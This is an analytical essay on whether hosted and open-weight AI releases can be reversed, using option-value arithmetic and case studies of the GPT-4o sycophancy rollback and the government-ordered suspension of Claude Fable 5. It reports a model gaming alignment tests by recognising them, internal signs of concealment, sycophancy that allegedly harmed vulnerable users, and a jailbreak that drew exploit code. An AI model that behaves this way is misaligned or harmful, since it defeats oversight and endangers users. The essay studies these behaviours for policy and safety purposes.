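# Reversible and irreversible AI releases, and how much understanding each should require

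## The argument from reversibility

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Developers release models to the public in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), as with OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 4. With open weights, the developer puts the file online for anyone to download, as with DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4.

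Whether a release can be reversed matters most when something goes wrong. A provider can withdraw a hosted model or roll it back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. With open weights, nobody can get back or disable the copies that others already hold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two partial remedies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the weights down, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can find a rehosted copy or use one already on a disk. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

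Some people draw from this a conclusion about knowledge. Nobody can yet explain in full how a large model produces its answers, and they ask how much of that explanation a developer should have before it lets others use the model. Their argument runs like this:

1. A provider can withdraw a model that it hosts.
2. It can therefore correct, after release, errors that it missed beforehand.
3. So it needs to understand less about the model before it releases it.
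4. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
5. So a developer that wants to publish weights should face the strictest understanding requirement, meaning the evidence about how the model works inside that must exist before a release step.

The industry has long made these claims about hosting and recall. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says it released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019, beginning with a small version and looking for misuse after each stage. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In 2020 it put the much more capable GPT-3 behind an API instead, partly to earn money and partly because with an open release "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI sells hosted access, so its account is hardly neutral, but it gives a good example.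 Together with Microsoft, it detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If those groups had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not have seen what they were doing.

OpenAI did not draw the conclusion about understanding, however. It wanted developers of the most expensive models to assess catastrophic risk whether they planned hosted access or open weights, with extra tests for how outsiders could modify a published model. It did not set a lower standard for hosted models or ask any developer to understand a model's internals.

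The argument is weakest where it infers that a provider needs to understand less because it can correct errors. This follows only if the provider notices the error in time and can also undo its effects. Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility remains poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. For AI, it helps to distinguish access, which a provider can end, from harm, which it often cannot undo. For example, if a hosted model helps someone steal a hospital's records, withdrawing the model does not bring the records back.

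### The release steps

There are also options other than hosted and open release. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from fully closed models to models whose weights, data and code are all public. Five steps matter for withdrawal. Staged release means widening access one step at a time, with a decision before each.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
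|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and its own automated systems | Stop the model, retrain it, read every log |
| Vetted testers | Outsiders whom it has chosen | End their access, ask them what they found |
| Hosted access | Customers or the general public, through an app or API | Watch usage, update filters, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train the model further on the provider's servers | All of the above, plus screen the training data and delete the modified versions |
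| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Publish a repaired version and advise people to use it |

The developer's control shrinks a little with each step toward open release, up to hosted fine-tuning, and nearly vanishes after that. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the break at the same point, after which the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

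The early steps also carry risks, and a developer may want evidence even before internal use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour window of alignment tests (tests of whether a model's aims match its developer's intentions) before it made Claude Mythos Preview available in agentic tools, in which a model acts by itself. *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes about a model), describes the procedure.

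### Why an irreversible step costs more

The economics of irreversible decisions goes back to two papers about land and nature, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the basic model in a form that is easy to apply to AI.

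In the first of two periods, a planner decides whether to build on a tract of wild land or preserve it. Building is permanent, while preserving leaves both choices open for the second period. Nobody knows at first which use will be more valuable, but this becomes clear by the start of the second period.

Now compare two planners. The hasty planner replaces the uncertain future values by their averages and settles the future use of the land today. The patient planner preserves the land for one period, learns which use is worth more, and then chooses. Write D for the second-period value of the land if someone has built on it, N for its value if nobody has, and E for the average over everything that might turn out. The patient planner's advantage in the second period is

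E[max(N, D)] − max(E[N], E[D]).

This quantity can never be negative, because a planner who chooses after learning can always make the same choice as one who chose before, and will sometimes make a better one. Economists call it option value, or quasi-option value, and anyone who builds in the first period gives it up. A project that looks worthwhile on average can therefore still be wrong to start today. Fisher stresses that this holds even for a planner who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

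The OECD says the decision rule must combine uncertainty and irreversibility with the opportunity to learn more. A planner who would know no more next year than today gains nothing by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning about a new technology by doing, which means scaling it up and seeing what happens, from learning by letting time pass. The case for staged release depends heavily on learning by doing. A hosted model produces evidence from real users while the provider can still withdraw it, and OpenAI defends its practice on these grounds, since "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

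*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the principle holds in more problems than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Publishing weights does not obviously fall under that exception. A harder problem is that waiting may have its own disadvantages, which the arithmetic below leaves out at first.

### A worked example

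Suppose a model will be useful for ten periods and bring a benefit of 10 in each. With probability p, it has a serious flaw that does damage of 150 in every period it is in use. Without the flaw, the model is worth 100.

If the developer hosts the model, discovers the flaw after one period and withdraws the model, a flawed model is worth one period's benefit minus one period's damage, or −140. The expected value of release is then 100(1 − p) − 140p, or 100 − 240p. If the developer has published the weights and the flaw does damage for all ten periods, a flawed model is worth 100 − 1,500, or −1,400, and the expected value is 100(1 − p) − 1,400p, or 100 − 1,500p. Setting each expression to zero and solving for p gives the tolerable flaw probability, the chance of a serious flaw at which releasing breaks even.

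| | Withdrawn after one period | Never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the model is sound | 100 | 100 |
| Value if the model is flawed | −140 | −1,400 |
| Expected value | 100 − 240p | 100 − 1,500p |
| Tolerable flaw probability | 41.7% | 6.7% |
| Expected value at p = 5% | 88 | 25 |
| Worth of knowing beforehand, at p = 5% | 7 | 70 |

The model and the flaw are the same in both columns, yet a developer that can withdraw the model may release it at a flaw probability about six times as high. At a flaw probability of 5%, both releases are worth making, but the permanent one is worth 63 less. This difference is exactly the option value described in 1974. Over the nine periods after the first, a published model is worth 22.5 on average to a developer that must commit now, and 85.5 to one that first learns whether the flaw exists and publishes only a sound model.

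The last row of the table gives the reversibility argument its best support. If a test could show for certain, before release, whether the flaw is there, the developer would release only sound models and expect 95. The test would add 7 to the developer's expected value for a hosted model and 70 for published weights. Evidence before release is therefore worth much more when the step is permanent, and a developer should be willing to spend much more to get it.

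All of these numbers rest on assumptions that favour the hosted model:

- **Constant harm.** The flaw does 150 of damage in every period, however many people use the model. A flaw that could do 1,500 of damage in its first period would make hosting as bad as publishing, because withdrawal would come too late.
- **Certain discovery.** The provider always finds the flaw after exactly one period. In practice there is a detection lag, the time between the start of a harm and its discovery, and nothing fixes its length. A harm that nobody ever traces to the model goes on as if the weights were public.
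- **Complete withdrawal.** Once the provider switches the model off, all damage stops. That fails if outsiders have obtained the weights by theft or accident (weight leakage), and also if users have come to depend on the model so much that switching it off does damage too.

The example also treats not releasing as worth zero, and this assumption works against publication. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models release with a one-time penalty for copies that nobody can recall, but adds that withholding weights delays some people more than others. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a comparable model, copy one by training on a hosted model's outputs, or wait for a foreign release, while the maintainers of a small software project may have none of these options. In Commey's baseline, restriction gives sophisticated attackers a head start, because they need about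 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders need about 1.43.

They are assumptions rather than measurements, and Commey reports that the results depend strongly on the range of values allowed. Each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, is best for some values in that range. Permanence is a real drawback of publishing, but other terms in the model can outweigh it, and 6.7% is not a universal threshold.

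The 150 may also be too high if people can already do the same damage with other tools. The relevant measure is then marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that this reasoning can mislead, because a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can raise the total a great deal.

### More caution or more understanding

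The arithmetic implies that a developer should be more confident before it publishes weights than before it hosts a model, but it doesn't establish what kind of evidence should provide that confidence. The test worth 70 could be a test of internals, a month of attacks by outside experts, or a year of hosted use with no sign of trouble. The reversibility argument concludes that the developer needs more understanding of internals, but its premises support only more caution.

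People who take irreversibility very seriously often ask for safety testing rather than knowledge of a model's internals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and recommends thorough testing before release and independent evaluation of the risks. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Krueger's point could support a call for knowledge of internals, but Zhang asks for better-designed tests, built around explicit profiles of the attackers the developer fears. Proposals to vary the requirements by release step, such as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), also base them on demonstrated safety and context.

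There is a good argument for looking inside models, but it starts from a different worry. *When can we trust model evaluations?* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether its aims are benign. Behavioural tests are probably fine for capabilities, but they are much weaker evidence about aims, because a model with bad aims could behave well while it believes it is being tested. If that is right, understanding a model's internals matters wherever the model might game its tests, and a hosted model can do that as easily as a published one.

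Much of the worry about open weights is that someone will download the model, remove its guardrails (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests) and use it to cause harm. That risk depends largely on the model's capabilities, which a developer can study by fine-tuning the model for harm and measuring what it can do. So although releasing weights is the step where a mistake would do the most damage, it is not obviously the step where understanding the model's internals helps most.

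### Three grades of understanding

A requirement to understand a model's internals is limited by what mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations, can deliver. The explanations this research offers come in roughly three grades.

When evaluators use only behavioural tests, they give the model inputs and judge the outputs, without looking inside. This is commonly called black-box evaluation, and *The limits of black box evaluations* observes that it is the easiest kind to carry out and by far the most common. These tests can be demanding, and they catch a great deal. But Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so that a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

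**Evidence about particular mechanisms.** Researchers take one question about a model and answer it partly from its internal state. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, retells a case from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was picking the most ethical action in order to pass. So the researchers computed a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to its awareness of being under evaluation. One pair of contrasting prompts was enough to find it. They subtracted this direction while the model ran, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. (That is a rate of bad behaviour across tests. It is not a probability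 that the model has a serious flaw, and cannot stand in for p in the example above.)

The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and their fix was only partial, but it overturned a result that behavioural tests alone had got badly wrong. Developers have begun to publish such work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on white-box analyses, which use the model's internals. According to *Section 4a*, these analyses regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them.

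However, finding one mechanism doesn't rule out others. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that this research isn't a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe. In the worked example, evidence of this quality can change p, perhaps by a lot, but it won't bring p to zero.

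**Complete reverse engineering** would mean explaining a model's whole computation well enough to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a DeepMind team, calls even a near-complete version "far out of reach", though it does not rule out getting there with time and investment. Networks store many overlapping concepts in the same units, and dictionary learning, the leading method for separating them, leaves errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies will need five to ten years to reliably understand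 model internals.

Complete reverse engineering of a model is not yet possible, so requiring it before anyone publishes weights would in effect ban open weights. People who want a ban can defend it directly by arguing that the marginal risk is too high. A requirement for understanding that developers could meet would have to specify particular questions, such as whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the internal evidence that would answer them.

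## A rollback that worked: GPT-4o, April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chat app, ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI noticed the problem within three days and restored the earlier version. This is close to an ideal case for the reversibility argument, because the flaw was easy to see and OpenAI controlled every copy of the model.

### Five days in April

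OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company posted on 2 May, gives the dates:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users.
- On Friday 25 April, it completed the rollout. Over the next two days its staff watched usage, internal signals and user feedback.
- By Sunday 27 April, they could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. This removed much of the harm quickly.
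- On Monday 28 April, they began a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

A developer that has published weights can do neither of the last two things.

OpenAI calls the flaw sycophancy. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect people's mental health and lead them to rely on the model emotionally.

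### How the flattery got in

To make an update, OpenAI takes a base model, fine-tunes it on good example answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. The relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

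The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, involving user feedback, fresher data, and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from earlier the same week, had given only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback.

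Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer scores 0.85 and the flattering one 0.675, so training still favours candour. If a second change pushes the same way with the same weight, pleasing the user counts for half of the total. The candid answer then scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery, although tests of either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

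### Why the review missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experts talk to the model at length, checked for safety problems, and ran an A/B test comparing the candidate with the existing version on a small number of users. Only some of these checks could stop a launch, including the safety tests, which covered mostly direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its overall progress.

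OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages the behaviour and people at the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update, and chose to launch it. It later called this the wrong decision.

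The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, judged that the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the people who had talked to the model. OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, and then treated users' approval in the A/B test as a reason to release it. The test was a poor check on sycophancy in particular, because a model that pleases people too much will do well in both training and the test.

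OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to consider an early trial with volunteers, and to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. These remedies concern behaviour and procedure, and none requires the company to explain what happens inside the model.

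### Would a look inside have caught it?

Researchers can look for sycophancy inside a model. In 2025 Chen and colleagues showed that they could control it with a persona vector, which is a steering vector (like the one Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5) for a character trait. Researchers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or leave the model unaltered and measure how strongly its internal activity points in the vector's direction. In principle, OpenAI could have measured this in GPT-4o before and after the update to see whether the model had moved toward flattery.

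*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives some idea of how well this works, though it tests suppression rather than detection. The researchers steered Gemma and Qwen, two families of open-weight models, with existing vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge. They compared these with contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard method that builds a vector for the trait itself, here sycophancy. Measured by the change in logits, the raw scores from which a model picks its words, the best critical role reduced sycophancy 68% as much as CAA on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. In a small check, the models got all 16 facts right with the skeptic and judge vectors, as they did without steering.

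The same experiments show why a developer couldn't use such a tool without further work. The researchers had to tune the strength of each vector for the task, and a role's name only partly predicted whether its vector would help. An AI system graded the factual check afterwards, and nobody tested whether the steered models kept their general abilities. The role vectors also pointed in quite different directions from the CAA vector. The researchers caution that this does not prove that different mechanisms are at work, but it does suggest that a developer monitoring one direction might miss a change along another.

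In April 2025, though, the main obstacle was that nobody had set out to measure flattery. Anyone who thought of building a sycophancy vector for GPT-4o would also have thought of a simpler test, such as telling the model something false and seeing whether it agreed. Unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had recognised its tests, GPT-4o flattered openly, and some testers sensed it.

Internal readings might still have caught a small shift toward flattery that short test conversations did not bring out, or one that appeared only when memory was on. A standing collection of general vectors might also detect a trait that nobody had thought to test for. The success of the role vectors makes this a little more plausible, but the researchers did not try those vectors on any other kind of misalignment.

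### What the rollback left in place

The rollback changed the answers people got from then on, but it could not undo the effects of conversations they had already had. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI wrote that many of them had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before. If the model encouraged somebody to quit a job or break with a relative that weekend, the rollback on Tuesday would not reverse that decision.

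The rollback also did not change people's dependence on GPT-4o, which became visible when OpenAI tried to remove the model altogether. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and told a reporter that it would "replace all other models in ChatGPT" (VentureBeat, *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*). Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Once an account had GPT-5, the older models were gone, and old GPT-4o chats opened in the new one.

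Users objected at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was again a default option for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

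OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now had some of those qualities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be half a million people if the figure applied to 500 million. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still reach it through the API.

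OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off at any time, and did so in August, but restored it within days because so many people wanted it back. The model's popularity made it harder to withdraw, and its warmth contributed to both its popularity and its risk.

### The lawsuits

Families, estates and state governments have sued OpenAI over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT, and many of the claims concern GPT-4o. The main ones stood as follows at the latest reports:

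- Matt and Maria Raine sued in 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies the claim and blames his misuse of the product. The case is now part of a joint proceeding in San Francisco.
- In November 2025, two legal groups that represent families against technology companies asked for that joint proceeding. Their petition covered eight cases and listed "heightened sycophancy" among the features that they say fostered psychological dependency. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February 2026, joined twelve cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for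 ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits.
- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The suit for Adams's estate belongs to the joint proceeding, while his own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the two suits were an improper duplication, but on 13 April 2026 a federal judge let both continue, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.
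- The parents of Bowen Wan sued on 27 October 2026, the date given in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy, died around 12 February. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and urged her to hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the claims as unproven and contested. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it had since discontinued the model.
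- Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

Courts have not settled whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that they are suing over design choices. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that a court accepted similar reasoning in a case against another chatbot company,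 Character Technologies.

If the plaintiffs are right, the rollback fixed less than it seemed to, because the version OpenAI restored was also dangerous to some users. Soelberg and Adams died more than three months after the rollback, and Wan more than nine months after it. A rollback helps only if the earlier version was safe. The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, also raises the possibility that the problem continued after GPT-4o. Much of his father's claim concerns conversations from late March onwards, weeks after the model was removed from the ordinary app.

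### What a longer detection lag does to the arithmetic

The worked example assumed that a provider finds a flaw after one period and withdraws the model. Suppose instead that this takes *k* periods. A flawed model then brings a benefit of 10 and damage of 150 in each of them, so it is worth −140*k*. The expected value of release becomes 100(1 − *p*) − 140*kp*, which reaches zero when

*p* = 100 / (100 + 140*k*).

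| Periods until withdrawal | Value if the model is flawed | Tolerable flaw probability | Worth of knowing beforehand, at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −140 | 41.7% | 7 |
| 2 | −280 | 26.3% | 14 |
| 5 | −700 | 12.5% | 35 |
| 10 | −1,400 | 6.7% | 70 |

With a lag of ten periods, the hosted model is in the same position as published weights, because the provider can still withdraw it but never does so in time. A perfect test before release is worth 7 more for each extra period the flaw would otherwise have lasted.

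A provider rarely knows the lag in advance, but only the average lag matters because losses rise in proportion to it. Suppose a provider catches three out of four flaws after one period and never notices the fourth. The average lag is then 3.25 periods, and the tolerable flaw probability falls to 18%. A few unnoticed flaws affect the result more than many caught promptly.

GPT-4o gives an example of each extreme. Let a period be one month. The April update was in use for about five days, a sixth of a period, and the formula gives a tolerable flaw probability of about 81%. On those terms, OpenAI could reasonably have released the update with serious doubts about it. But the restored version stayed in ChatGPT, apart from the interruption in August, for about nine and a half months. If it did have the flaw that the families allege, the tolerable probability was about 7%. (The damage figure of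 150 is invented, so these percentages show how much the lag matters and say nothing about how dangerous GPT-4o was.)

The formula counts time until withdrawal, so a delay after discovering a problem adds as much loss as an equal delay in discovering it. OpenAI knew by the end of April 2025 that GPT-4o could become sycophantic, and by August that some people were deeply attached to it. Withdrawing a model can also do harm. If people's distress at losing it counts as a further loss of 60, the tolerable probability after one period drops from 41.7% to 33.3%.

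OpenAI found the April flaw quickly because millions of people could see it and many complained. Other harms are much harder to detect. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to hide a plan from their doctor is unlikely to report it, and may even give the answer a thumbs-up. The provider may learn of it only when a family reads the chat logs or a lawyer files a complaint. For flaws like this, a developer should want nearly as much evidence before hosting a model as before publishing its weights. For GPT-4o, that evidence would have included tests designed with vulnerable users in mind, using conversations as long as real ones.

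## A withdrawal ordered by government: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o because it was unhappy with the model, but Anthropic believed Claude Fable 5 was safe and withdrew it because the US government left it little choice. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, switched it off worldwide on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

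Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post from the end of the dispute, it is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, who use it to defend their software. It offered Fable 5 to everyone and relied on guardrails to prevent users from accessing the hacking abilities.

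### From a phone call to a shutdown

The dispute began at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its guardrails, while stress-testing Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another matter. Officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

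Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Anthropic argued instead of complying, and a written order followed.

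| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and set the 90-minute deadline |
| 5:21 pm | The written order reaches Anthropic |
| 9:01 pm | Fable 5 still works for Simon Willison in the Claude app |
| 9:57 pm | Last successful request in Willison's log |
| 9:59 pm | First failed request |

Claude Fable 5 stopped answering one user 4 hours and 38 minutes after the government's order reached Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived, and Willison (2026) recorded the first failure with a script that sent the model a one-word greeting about once a minute. Willison was testing from a single account, but Axios also puts the end of access at about 10 pm. Anthropic may have spent some of that time on argument and legal advice, so a provider that wanted to stop a model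 could probably do it faster.

The detection lag was short too. Amazon found the bypass within three days of the release because its researchers were deliberately looking for one.

### An order about foreigners that stopped everyone

The government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, but it did not order a shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set the requirement in a letter, in which he threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

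Under the "deemed export" standard in US export law, letting a foreign national inside the United States use a controlled technology counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered foreign customers inside and outside the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

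A provider can switch off a hosted model for everyone, but it must already know who its users are to switch it off for only some of them. Most services ask for an email address and a payment card. If governments want narrower withdrawals, providers will have to collect more information about their users before anything goes wrong, which has drawbacks. Even that might not be enough, because many people reach a model through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that affected businesses find every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to the models.

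The legal basis of the order was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, and called the legal ground "very shaky". Anthropic complied, so the model went offline without a court having to rule on the order.

### What Anthropic changed before the return

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

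Anthropic repaired the guardrails with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. The classifier is separate from the main model, so a developer can replace it without retraining the model. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique and doesn't measure how many others would work. The company expects people to find more techniques, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

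Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. That requirement would have worked as a ban, as would a demand for complete reverse engineering before anyone publishes weights. Anthropic argued that the same standard across the industry would halt new releases altogether. The government eventually accepted less, lifting the controls on 30 June after Anthropic had dealt with the one reported bypass technique and agreed to cooperate on future ones.

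Anthropic says that, before the model's return, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, also reports tests of both sets. But the source for the favourable verdict is Anthropic, which benefits from it, and CAISI may not have been free to publish its own. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that, days after a 2 June presidential order on AI, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

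None of the published conditions concerned the model's internals. According to Lutnick's summary, quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and releases, and report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. The joint research could include interpretability, but the agreement did not require it.

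Understanding the model's internals probably would not have resolved this dispute. The two sides disagreed about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, and the way to find out was to give other models the same task. Better knowledge of how Fable 5 represents hostile requests might one day help Anthropic build guardrails that distinguish attack from defence more precisely and block fewer harmless requests, but it would not have settled whether Lutnick should lift the order.

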